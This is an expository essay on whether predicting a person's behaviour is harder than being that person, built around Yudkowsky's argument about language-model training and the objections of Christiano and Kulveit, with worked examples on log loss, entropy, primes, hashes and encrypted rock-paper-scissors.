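# Whether predicting what a person will do is harder than being that person

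## Being a person, imitating one and predicting one

People can answer a question or pick a dish from a menu without first predicting what they will do. Anyone else who wants to know the answer or the dish in advance has to work it out from partial evidence about that person. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people predict what others will do, and since the middle of the twentieth century information theory has offered a way to score such predictions. People still disagree about whether predicting an act takes more knowledge, skill or computation than performing it. The question became a practical one when engineers began to build machines by training them to predict human writing.

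Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, separates the three tasks with an example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Somebody asks a person to make up random words, and she says four, the last being "mongo". Choosing it took her almost no effort, since any other made-up word would have done as well. An imitator, asked to continue the list in the same vein, could offer "tessible" or "drunka" instead. A predictor has to name "mongo" before she says it, or at least give it a decent probability, after hearing the first three words and perhaps reading everything she ever posted online. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gives "mongo" a 20% probability, but does not claim that any existing system could.

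### Three tasks

In this report, the target is the person whose behaviour is at issue. Producing means being the target and acting, which does not require forecasting one's own act. Imitating means generating behaviour typical of the target, without having to match what the target actually does. Predicting means assigning probabilities to what the target will actually do. The predictor is whoever or whatever assigns them, such as a spouse or a computer program.

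In symbols, the target draws an act $Y$ from a distribution $p(Y \mid s, c)$, where $c$ is the situation and $s$ is the target's hidden state. The hidden state consists of the facts about her that shape the act and that the predictor cannot see, such as memories, mood or a choice she has made in secret. The act may be partly random, but if $s$ and $c$ fully determine it, one act has probability 1. The predictor has only some evidence $E$, such as the three earlier words and the posting history, and states a distribution $q(Y \mid E)$.

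The best forecast that the evidence permits is an average over everything the predictor cannot see:

$$p(Y \mid E) = \sum_{s,c} p(s, c \mid E)\; p(Y \mid s, c)$$

(This assumes that the evidence affects the probability of the act only through the state and the situation.) Each term multiplies the probability, given the evidence, that the target is in state $s$ and situation $c$ by the probability of the act given that state and situation. The target doesn't need the first probability, because she is already in one state and acts from it. The formula defines only the right answer, so a predictor may reach that answer by any shortcut, or get close enough to it without considering hidden states.

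Predicting someone's next words can depend heavily on context that the predictor may not see. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, a 2026 paper on the statistics of next-word prediction, gives the example of a sentence about people ordering something. A predictor who remembers only the last few words might expect "three course menu", while one who knows that the scene is friends in a bar shifts probability to "beer" and "wine". *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models a speaker whose context influences what she means, and whose meaning and context together influence the words she picks. The listener in that model shares her context and works back from the words to the meaning. A predictor has to guess the words before they are spoken, and usually knows less of the context.

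In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a predictor who would not need this inference. He had people guess a text letter by letter, and he imagined that one of them had a twin, identical mathematically as well as biologically, who would respond in the same way to the same problem. Such a twin could predict the guesser's response by doing the same task and observing their own response. Ordinary predictors do not have the target's hidden state, so they have to rely on $E$.

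Imitating seems easier than predicting in the "mongo" case, mainly because the imitator can ignore the evidence. Any nonsense word in the right style will pass, whereas the predictor does worse for every clue he fails to use. But imitation is not always easier. Computer scientists distinguish a generator, which outputs samples from a distribution, from an evaluator, which returns the probability of any given outcome. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) explains that anyone with unlimited computation can convert one into the other, at least when the outcomes are discrete. With limited computation, the conversion may be impractical. The computer scientist Moni Naor constructed distributions that are efficient to evaluate but, as far as researchers can tell, hard to generate samples from, which is the reverse of what the "mongo" case suggests.

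### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for comparing predictors is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A predictor that gave the true word a 50% probability loses 1 bit. Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which gave "mongo" 20%, loses 2.32 bits, and a predictor that gave it 1% loses 6.64. The loss is zero only if the predictor was certain of the right outcome, and infinite if it was certain of a wrong one.

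Suppose now that a predictor faces the same evidence $e$ many times. The average loss splits in two:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid e)\log\frac{1}{q(y \mid e)} = \sum_y p(y \mid e)\log\frac{1}{p(y \mid e)} + \sum_y p(y \mid e)\log\frac{p(y \mid e)}{q(y \mid e)}$$

Averaging over all the evidence that might turn up gives

$$\text{average log loss} = H(Y \mid E) + \text{average divergence of } q \text{ from } p$$

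The first term, the conditional entropy, is the entropy floor, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach with that evidence. The second is the predictor's error. It is never negative and is zero only if $q$ equals the true $p(Y \mid E)$, so a predictor who wants a low loss does best to state the probabilities he believes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the same identity to language models and concludes that a bigger model with more training data can shrink the second term but not the first.

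More evidence can lower the floor, however, as Shannon's measurements on English text show. A guesser who knows only how common each letter is faces about 4.14 bits of uncertainty per letter. Shannon estimated that this falls to roughly 1 bit when the guesser knows the preceding 100 letters. In his experiments, one subject guessed the next letter on the first try 60 times in 100 when shown the previous 14 letters, and 80 times in 100 when shown the previous 100. The samples were all from a biography of Jefferson, so the gain came from what the guesser knew about the text.

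Majumdar divides what the predictor lacks into context that someone could in principle supply, such as a user's style preferences, and subjective matters that have no fixed value. A similar division applies to predicting a person. A secret choice belongs in the first group because the person could reveal it, while any randomness that remains in the act once $s$ and $c$ are completely known belongs in the second.

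A predictor's loss can be high even when harder thinking would not reduce it. Suppose the target tosses a fair coin in private and says "mongo" for heads and "ringa" for tails. She has seen the coin, so she knows which word she will say. A predictor who has not seen it should assign 50% to each word, and he will lose 1 bit on every toss, however intelligent he is. If he assigns 90% to "mongo" instead, his average loss rises to about 1.74 bits per toss, and the extra 0.74 bits are due to his own error.

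Suppose the target instead truthfully reports whether the thousandth decimal of pi is odd or even. A predictor that skips the calculation and gives each answer 50% again loses 1 bit. Here the floor is zero because the question determines the answer, so a predictor that calculates the digit loses nothing. The same loss can therefore come from a task with nothing left to work out or from one with all the work still to do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the coin case precise. It measures the learnable structure in data by the length of the program that, within a time limit, gives the shortest total description of program and data together. For fair coin tosses, that length stays below a small constant however many tosses there are, while the unpredictable part grows by one bit per toss.

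*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell how much of a model's loss on a single word is floor and how much is the model's error, at least not without asking people. Separating the two is harder when predicting a particular person, because she answers a given question in a given state only once, and nobody can put her back in that state to see what else she might have said.

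A practical substitute is retest consistency. Researchers ask the same people the same questions twice, perhaps a couple of weeks apart, and count how often their answers match. If a person repeats her own answers 80% of the time and a predictor matches her first answers 60% of the time, researchers can report the predictor's score as 60/80, or 75% of her agreement with herself. This score is much fairer than the raw 60% because it accounts for her own inconsistency.

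Retest consistency is a benchmark for predictors, but a predictor can exceed it. If a target answers "yes" with probability 0.8, independently on each occasion, her two answers agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. A predictor who always says "yes" is right 80% of the time, which is higher than the target's agreement with herself and requires no special insight into her. Retest consistency also falls if the target changes her mind between the two sessions, and rises if she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent.

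### What "harder" can mean

People who argue about whether prediction is harder than production often have different costs in mind.

One difficulty for the predictor is getting data about the target. Someone who wants to predict "mongo" may need the target's posting history or years of acquaintance with her, while the target already has her own memories. Data on past tosses would not help with the private coin toss, because the predictor would need to see that particular toss.

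Learning a model, which means turning examples into a general ability to forecast, also takes effort. A friend learns slowly, over years, and afterwards can often tell at once what the target will order. A neural network learns through training. Finzi and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per adjustable number in the network for each word or piece of a word, compared with about two for scoring one later. Because training runs through an enormous amount of text, it can take far more computation than any single forecast.

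The last is the computation that each prediction takes after the learning is done. The entropy floor leaves this out because its definition allows the predictor unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues show how much this can leave out using a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. A predictor with unlimited power is uncertain only about the seed. For a predictor with realistic computing power and no seed, nearly every bit in the string is as hard to predict as a coin toss (assuming, as cryptographers do, that such generators exist). Whoever holds the seed can produce the string quickly, and anyone can imitate it by tossing coins. The mathematics doesn't settle whether people are at all like this.

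### How language models revived the question

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Engineers train it by running it over a very large body of text, computing its log loss on each token that actually came next, and adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result of this pretraining as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of stored replies. Companies usually then train the same weights further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human raters' preferences, so a finished chat assistant is no longer purely a predictor of human text. To generate text, software picks a token from the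 model's distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. People therefore use the model to produce text as an imitator would, although pretraining scored it as a predictor.

Because people write the text, predicting it also involves hidden states. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose thinking of an advanced language model as a predictor that infers from the text so far which states of the world, including the writer's surroundings, were likely to have produced it. They argue that modelling the writer alone would not be enough, because what people write depends so heavily on their environment. They offer this as a way of thinking about such models, not as a measured result, and they list rival descriptions, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb.

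People were actively debating the comparison between being a person and predicting one by April 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was new. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering a common argument that these systems cannot become smarter than human text because engineers only train them to imitate it. A later commenter objected that developers had since added machine-made data and other kinds of training, so by 2024 it no longer mattered in practice how a model trained only to predict human text would turn out. That is a fair point about forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it does not affect the comparison between the two tasks.

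Yudkowsky thinks predicting a person is harder than being one, because the predictor must infer things the person never has to work out. Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who replied to him, doubt that the comparison has a single answer, because it depends on how well the predictor has to do and with what resources. Others hold that prediction often requires few resources, because much of what people do follows regular patterns that a predictor can learn without retracing their thoughts.

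## The case that predicting a person is harder than being one

Yudkowsky set out to refute the belief that a system trained on human text cannot surpass the people who wrote it. The belief is appealing because a model could in principle predict the text by modelling those people, and would not need any knowledge or skill that they all lacked. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier post against the same belief, illustrates the appeal with the genome of the next pandemic virus. Nobody knows that genome, so it appears in no text, and a model can predict all existing text without knowing it.

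BabyBeluga, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, had heard skilled engineers at Google argue that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, rejected the idea that a system that learns to predict people can only copy them, though he agreed that it looks that way on the surface.

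Yudkowsky begins by asking the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and to decide whether this task can require more intelligence than the smartest author has. His examples are meant to show that it can.

### Answers printed before their source

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer of one line picked 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote "8633, 89, 97". A predictor reading from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict the 89. With numbers this small, anyone can do that by trying one prime after another. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical method for ordinary computers, and Yudkowsky says that GPT will not manage it. Predicting the line is harder than writing it only because the product comes first. If the primes came first, the predictor could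 multiply them to get the product, as the writer did.

Hashes work the same way. A hash function turns any text into a short string that looks random. Computing the string is quick, but nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown text from the output of a good hash function. If a page prints a hash and then the text that produced it, the author only had to run the function, while the predictor has to reverse it to predict the text.

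Yudkowsky uses hashes to separate predicting from imitating. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can pick any sentence, compute its hash and print the hash first, and the second will find nothing wrong even if it can compute hashes itself. (Christiano notes that continuing a given text in a convincing way is harder than this, and an imitator who had to continue from somebody else's hash would indeed lose the freedom to choose.)

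A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked out how training would affect a model that can compute hashes but not reverse them, when each hash appears before its text and the texts vary too much for anyone to guess the hash. The model's best policy is to give each possible character of the hash equal probability, then predict the text as if the hash were not there. With sixteen possible characters, its loss is 4 bits per character of the hash. When used to generate such a page, the model produces a random string followed by an unrelated sentence. It could have produced a perfect imitation by choosing the sentence first and computing its hash, but training steers it away from this method because the method would not improve its predictions.

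### Text that reports the world

Some text is hard to predict because its author was reporting something. A scientist writing a results section copies numbers from an instrument, and a journalist writes down what happened that day. Neither needed to foresee what they reported. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked that scientists who could predict their results would not have needed to run the experiment. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the general idea that text is a shadow of the processes behind it, and learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

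Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later restated the point in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a medical report describes a patient who became confused and started to shake on the third day in hospital, then begins to state the patient's blood ammonia level. The next word could be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor was reporting a measurement, but the predictor has to judge what was happening in the patient's body.

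*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) extends this to a disease that nobody understands. Doctors record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A crude model can predict this to some extent because "cough" and "fever" often appear close together. But to keep improving on such cases, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had. This is plausible, although a network could also become quite accurate by learning more associations, and the thought experiment cannot show which a real network would do.

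*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives an example that depends less on what counts as a theory. Suppose people have posted online many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any person. To predict the moves well, a model has to work out what Stockfish would play, which requires playing at Stockfish's level.

### Text that depends on one writer

People make mistakes without planning to, and a predictor has to say beforehand which ones they will make. Suppose a woman misspells one word in a hundred. An imitator can misspell words at the same rate and pass for her. A predictor who knows only the rate loses about 0.08 bits per word over the spelling, even if someone tells him each word she means to write. If her errors all come from a few words that she always gets wrong, a predictor who has noticed this loses nothing. She may not have noticed it herself.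 (Yudkowsky adds that an actress who reproduces someone's errors correctly need not be prone to them.)

An author may spend days on a page and delete most of what they write before publishing it. GPT-4 had to predict each token of that page in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at 200 steps "or however many layers it's got". Suppose a published proof opens with a clever substitution that the author found after a week of failed attempts. Those attempts aren't on the page, yet the model has to predict the substitution immediately. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a rap battle that takes an hour to write.

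Some of this difficulty comes from how engineers built the predictor, and would disappear if it could spend a week on a single token. Sutskever told Patel that the models of the time were bad at silent multi-step reasoning but quite good when they could "think out loud". A model can't do that during pretraining, because the next token it has to predict is always the next one in the author's published text.

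The last of the four made-up words is "mongo". Yudkowsky guesses that predicting it takes more than a general ability to simulate people and a little extra work to decide which person to simulate. Identifying the speaker so exactly that one nonsense word stands out seems to him noticeably harder mental work than saying the word. He compares it to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which nobody does by first acquiring the ability to be any handaxe and then choosing which one to be. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone predicting another person can draw on having roughly the same kind of mind, which isn't possible with flint.

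### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the token that actually came next, across all the text in the collection.
2. That token often depends on things the author had but did not put in the earlier text, such as two chosen primes, a lab result, a week of work or a whim.
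3. Authors can use these things without being able to work them out from the earlier text.
4. So predicting a text well can take more ability than writing it.
5. So a model that has reached human ability can still reduce its loss by becoming more capable.
6. So the training task is harder than being an actual human.
7. The training task is also different from being a human.
8. So it would be surprising if a model that became good at the task thought the way humans do.

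The argument is sound up to the claim that a model can still gain from ability beyond the human level. One example is enough to show that a predictor may need more ability than the author, and the list of primes is such an example if factoring large numbers is hard.

Yudkowsky next calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human, a claim readers disagreed about. In the comments on his post, he explained that he meant being an actual human is not enough to solve the task. That follows, but it adds little to the claim that training continues to reward ability past the human level.

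Other readers took Yudkowsky to be comparing two tasks, predicting text and being human. A later reviewer of his post objected that there is no upper limit to how well one can do at being human either, since more intelligent people do better at achieving goals, leaving descendants or whatever else one takes the task to be. The reviewer suspected a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Another commenter defended the post by reading it as a claim about what training rewards at roughly human ability, which does not require ranking the two tasks. On that reading the defence succeeds, but only for the modest claim.

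Some text is very hard to predict, but the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with primes or hashes. Ward A, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives the same weight to predicting "capital" after "the". If only a few pages list products of large primes, learning to factor them would barely reduce a model's average loss, so training might never produce that ability even if it rewards it in principle.

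The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which infers a different way of thinking from a harder and different task. The reviewer pointed out that the task's difficulty hardly matters here, so any support for the conclusion has to come from the task being different. How different it is remains open to question. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the brain also depends heavily on a kind of prediction. He distinguishes what shaped a system from what the system is doing at a given moment. Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing mathematics may think about neither, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, knowing that engineers trained a network to predict text does not tell us what kind of thinking it uses to do so. Yudkowsky claims only that humanlike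 thinking would be surprising, and Christiano agrees with him about very capable models, but the description of the task does not settle whether they are right.

### People, the world and missing information

The examples differ in what determines the next word and in what the predictor lacks.

| What the predictor must foresee | What determines it | What the predictor mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
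| Two primes, given their product | Arithmetic | Computation |
| A text, given its hash | The hash function and the author's choice of text | Computation |
| The day's news | Events | Information |
| An experimental result | Nature | Information, or a good theory |
| A chess program's move | The program's calculation | Computation |
| A person's mistake | Her habits and some chance | Information about her |
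| A page written over several days | The author's knowledge and work | Computation, and information about the author |
| "Mongo" | The speaker's whim | Information about her |

Of Yudkowsky's examples, only the mistake, the slowly written page and "mongo" depend mainly on a particular person. Primes and hashes have the firmest mathematics behind them, but they would be just as hard to predict if a machine had written the list. They are therefore better evidence that text is hard to predict than that people are.

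Suppose the person being predicted secretly chooses two very large primes, announces their product and promises to reveal the primes in a minute. She can easily keep her promise, but anyone who wants to predict what she will say has to factor the number. This shows that predicting a person can be far harder than being that person, but people rarely choose their words this way, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

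The medical report is a more ordinary case in which predicting a person requires predicting the world. To predict whether the doctor will write "elevated", a predictor has to predict the patient's blood test result, because the doctor writes down what the test found. The same is true whenever the person being predicted reacts to something that she can see and the predictor cannot. Her advantage then comes from being able to look, not from being clever.

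Extra ability helps a predictor work out a digit of pi, but not the result of a private coin toss. The list of primes contains both kinds of difficulty. No predictor, however skilled, can know which product comes next, because that depends on which primes the writer picked. Once the product is written, it determines the two primes, apart from their order, and finding them is purely a matter of computation.

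"Mongo" looks more like the product than like the primes. Suppose a stranger thinks the speaker is equally likely to say any of 10,000 nonsense words. The stranger gives "mongo" a probability of 0.01% and loses 13.3 bits. To reach 20%, a predictor has to raise that probability 2,000-fold, which means finding about 11 bits of evidence in the speaker's first three words and everything she has posted. If she once had a cat called Mongo, a careful reader might find much of that evidence. If the word came from a passing association that left no trace, even the most intelligent possible predictor would do no better than the stranger. Yudkowsky stipulates that his imagined mind reaches 20%, so the example cannot show that people leave enough evidence for this. But a predictor who did reach 20%, and not by luck, would have done a great deal of inference that the speaker never had to do.

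Errors are only partly predictable. A careful observer can learn that someone always misspells the same word, but Kulveit objects that nobody can be expected to foresee a random slip.

### No ceiling at the level of the authors

Christiano and Kulveit reject parts of this argument, but both accept that learning to predict human text does not cap a system at human ability. The list of primes and the Stockfish games establish this, because a model only as capable as the best human author would still predict them badly and would lower its loss by improving. This is a claim about what training rewards. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* explicitly leaves open whether a given network could learn superhuman chess, which depends on how engineers build it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* claims only that there is no clear ceiling.

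The commenter titotal raised a good objection under Yudkowsky's post. A very advanced model trained on every chess game between humans would learn to predict what Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would do in a given position. Titotal granted that this takes a brilliant understanding of chess, but said the model would be learning to play human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner before listing the moves, a user could write that White wins and let a good enough model supply moves that fit, which he argued could produce superhuman play. Titotal answered that the model would still only be matching patterns in human games.

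A perfect predictor of Carlsen, used to generate moves, would play like Carlsen, mistakes included, so titotal is right that good prediction need not produce superhuman play. But foreseeing those mistakes might take more understanding than Carlsen had when he made them. The predictor could therefore understand more than its play reveals, and titotal's objection does not establish that prediction rewards only as much ability as Carlsen had.

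A network trained to predict human moves can even play better than the people it learned from. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* cites the Maia chess programs, each trained on games by human players of one fixed rating. To the commenter's knowledge, at least the weaker versions play much better than those players, probably because individual players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move in a position is often better than the move any one of them would make. The report is informal and gives no figures, but the explanation is simple and requires only an ability to predict the average player.

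Sutskever suggested to Patel a more ambitious way for a model to surpass the people whose writing it learned from. A model that has learned how people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce their behaviour might be able to guess what someone with far greater insight would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this should work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. Unlike with the prime numbers, there is no existing text to check the guess against, so success would depend on how well patterns learned from ordinary people apply to someone with far greater insight.

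## The case that the question has no single answer

In replies to Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit both object to his calling it a mathematical truth that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Christiano thinks that how hard a task is to do perfectly tells us little about a system that does it imperfectly. Kulveit thinks that nobody can compare "being a human" with predicting text without first saying how well each has to perform. Neither believes that training on human text limits a system to human ability.

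### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano grants that getting a perfect loss on GPT-4's task is obviously much harder than being human, and that training on that loss could therefore produce wildly superhuman systems. But a predictor can keep improving more or less indefinitely, and GPT-4 was far from the upper limit. He therefore doubts that calling the task difficult means much.

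Another commenter, antimonyanthony, asked why difficulty should matter less when a system is far from the limit. Christiano answered with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor the product of two very large primes.

A player who could decrypt the move would win every round. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the rounds. Christiano says that if a program trained on this game wins 33% of the time, the game's difficulty isn't an interesting fact about the program. In the intuitive sense, the game is easier than proving the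 theorem.

(The cipher has to mix fresh random data into each message. Anyone can encrypt with RSA's public key, so the player could otherwise encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and see which result matched.)

Suppose the opponent picks at random. A player who gives each move a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.58 bits per round. The lowest possible loss is zero, because the encrypted message determines the move, but no practical player can get near it. Now suppose the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and each of the other moves 30%. A player who notices this can always play paper and win 40% of the rounds. Winning a third of the rounds takes no skill, winning 40% takes some attention to the opponent's habits, and winning all of them requires breaking RSA. By contrast, a proof of Fermat's last theorem is either complete or not, so people can discuss how hard the theorem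 is to prove without first agreeing on a standard of success.

The game exaggerates the problem in one respect, because someone who has worked out half of a method for breaking a good cipher wins no more rounds than someone who has worked out none of it. With human text, a predictor can improve by learning grammar, then the subject, then the author's habits, so a system in training can keep moving towards perfect prediction. The difficulty of perfect prediction is therefore more informative about text than about the game. BabyBeluga replied to Christiano that the difficulty of a perfect loss was the whole point of the post, and that even very smart people find it far from obvious. Christiano's objection is compatible with that point, since it shows only that we can't infer how hard a task a real system has done from the difficulty of a perfect loss.

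### Human loss and model loss

Christiano also compares people and GPT-4 as though both were minimising a loss. For people, he uses genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes to later generations. He says a perfect loss on GPT-4's task is harder to achieve than being an ordinary human, but nearly perfect genetic fitness is probably harder to achieve than nearly perfect log loss on GPT-4's task. He also thinks the loss GPT-4 has actually reached is probably much easier to achieve than a human level of loss on the human task.

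Christiano doesn't argue for the last two judgements. One reason to believe the first is that a text predictor only has to state probabilities, while a person with nearly perfect fitness would have to foresee what rivals would do and then outdo them. The second was about GPT-4 in April 2023, and someone would have to repeat the comparison for a later model with a lower loss, which sets a stricter standard. Genetic fitness is also an odd measure of being human, since people rarely make everyday choices in order to have more descendants. Christiano allows for this by saying that the comparison holds only to the extent that people are optimising a loss at all.

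Even so, the comparisons show a problem with Yudkowsky's sentence. It measures a perfect predictor against an ordinary human, and its conclusion may well reverse if both are held to the same kind of standard.

### Brains also predict

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Kulveit objects that human brains also predict their sensory input and work to reduce the errors in those predictions. He argues that with no limit on how good the predictions must be, this task is about as general and difficult as predicting text, and amounts to understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. For example, a friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the detection of the Higgs boson. To do this, the friend's brain had to model what an enormous number of particle collisions would look like after detectors and computers had processed them.

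Kulveit says that predicting the activity of the retina's light-sensitive cells is, in the limit, clearly as difficult as predicting the next word on the internet. The list of primes makes this plausible. Someone reading it sees "8633" and then "89". To predict perfectly what the retina will register next, the reader's brain would have to factor 8633, just as a language model would. One person sees only a tiny part of the internet, so the two tasks are not the same, but both include problems that nobody knows how to solve.

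People do more than predict, however. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* says that people doing a maths problem don't feel that they are predicting anything. They just carry the one and go on to the next step. To show that people, too, face a task with no upper limit, Kulveit needs only the weaker claim that prediction is part of the brain's work.

He therefore calls the original comparison a type error, a programmer's term for combining things of incompatible kinds, such as subtracting a word from a number. Predicting text is a task. Being a human is not, unless someone names the task and says how well the human has to do it. Kulveit tries several ways of supplying the missing threshold:

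- With perfect performance on both sides, predicting the retina and predicting text are equally hard.
- Predicting the retina well enough to function as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but he finds this comparison uninformative.
- Predicting the retina, and doing the brain's other work, well enough to function as a typical human is hard to rank against predicting text as well as GPT-4. People usually manage the human task and would fail at GPT-4's, while GPT-4 would fail at the human one.

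A system can fail at a task that another system can do without being inferior overall. Kulveit's phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can remember, but people can do many things that the phone can't.

The number of people being predicted also matters. GPT-4 has to model the writing of all humanity, a task that doesn't suit a single human mind. Kulveit compares it to Amazon's recommendation system, which recommends products to a hundred million customers better than any one person could. A person who studied one customer's tastes in detail would probably do better than the system for that customer. He also imagines giving every human being one other human to study in depth, including everything that person had written, and expects that humanity would then predict text significantly better than GPT-4. Nobody has tried this, so it remains a guess about a 2023 model.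 But it shows that predicting everyone is a very different job from predicting one person studied in depth.

### A standard for the predictor

Kulveit's objection is strongest against comparing a whole human life with a whole training task. Comparing a single act, such as saying a word, with a prediction of that act is simpler. The person cannot fail, because whatever word she says is the one the predictor has to match, so only the predictor needs a standard of success.

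Let $C(\ell, E)$ be the least computation with which any predictor, once it has finished learning, can achieve an average log loss of $\ell$ or lower from evidence $E$. Let $C_0$ be the computation that the target uses to act. As far as computation goes, predicting is harder than producing when

$$C(\ell, E) > C_0$$

A stricter standard (a lower $\ell$) can raise the left side but never reduce it, because a predictor that meets a strict standard also meets every looser one. If $\ell$ is below the entropy floor $H(Y \mid E)$, no amount of computation is enough. If $\ell$ is as high as the loss from giving every possible act equal probability, the predictor needs almost no computation. So the same act by the same person can be easier to predict than to perform under a loose standard and harder under a strict one.

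Extra evidence can also make prediction easier. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, a player who obtains the decryption key can win every round with a quick calculation, while a player without it has no feasible way to do this reliably. How hard the game is therefore depends mainly on whether the player has the key.

### What a limited predictor should work on

Real predictors also have to decide what is worth predicting. Kulveit says people and language models both face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error as much as possible.

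He applies this to "mongo". He thinks a mind that could give the right nonsense word a 20% probability would belong in "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods", because it would need so much data and such abundant computing power. A smart but limited mind would probably not put much effort into text introduced as a list of random items. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "mongo" from 0.01% to 20% saved about 11 bits. If the same effort could instead save 0.05 bits on each of 1,000 ordinary words, it would save 50 bits in total, so a limited predictor should work on those words instead of "mongo".

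Kulveit overstates the case if he means nobody could ever guess such a word, since a friend might remember the speaker's old cat. He is more convincing about a predictor that has to guess such words regularly, for strangers.

He similarly divides errors into systematic and random ones, which he admits is a simplification. He says the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. Asked for 52 − 38, he takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5, and writes 26. A teacher who has spotted the faulty rule can follow it and predict 26, although she knows the answer is 14. Once she has found the rule, predicting the error takes about as much work as making it. But the pupil never had to find the rule, and this extra step supports Yudkowsky's view that prediction can take more skill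 than production.

Suppose the pupil also sometimes writes a wrong digit by a slip of the hand. The teacher can allow for this by giving other answers a little probability, but trying to foresee each slip would waste her time. Kulveit compares a mind that could foresee them to one that could predict lottery numbers. Whether the comparison holds depends on the teacher's evidence. If most of the slips happen when a noisy bus passes the classroom, a teacher who hears the bus can predict them better, and errors that looked random are partly systematic.

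Kulveit also uses the lottery to warn against reading too much into what a loss function rewards. Some people try to predict the winning numbers because they would gain from being right, but that is little evidence of what humans can do. Similarly, he thinks that a model's potential gain from factoring large numbers is little evidence of what the model can do.

### What Yudkowsky was claiming

Yudkowsky replied that he had been rebutting the claim that human ability sets a ceiling for the AI. He agreed with Kulveit that the AI's task would not be harder than the tasks humans evolved for if both were done perfectly, and said he had not meant otherwise.

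Kulveit still thought that some steps in the post did not follow from the ones before, or were not "locally valid", even though the conclusion was true. He was also unsure which tasks humans "evolved to solve", and asked whether sending people to the Moon counts as one. Since the tasks of both people and language models are unlimited, he thought it more useful to compare how the two are built and what limits they work under.

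He repeated the charge in a later review of the post. A commenter replied that the post is about the direction in which training pushes a system of roughly human ability, not about ranking two tasks. The commenter conceded that the lowest possible loss reveals little about the loss a given system will reach, but said this was beside the point. On this reading, "being an actual human" describes a level of ability, so there is no type error.

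This defence fits the sentence about mathematical truth, but the next sentence of the post calls the training task harder than "the task of being a human". That sounds like a comparison of tasks, so Kulveit is right about the wording. Another commenter suggested that the training task is harder than being human only in the sense that people do not do it as well as possible, which is also true of practically every other task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. On that reading the claim is true, but it isn't specific to predicting people.

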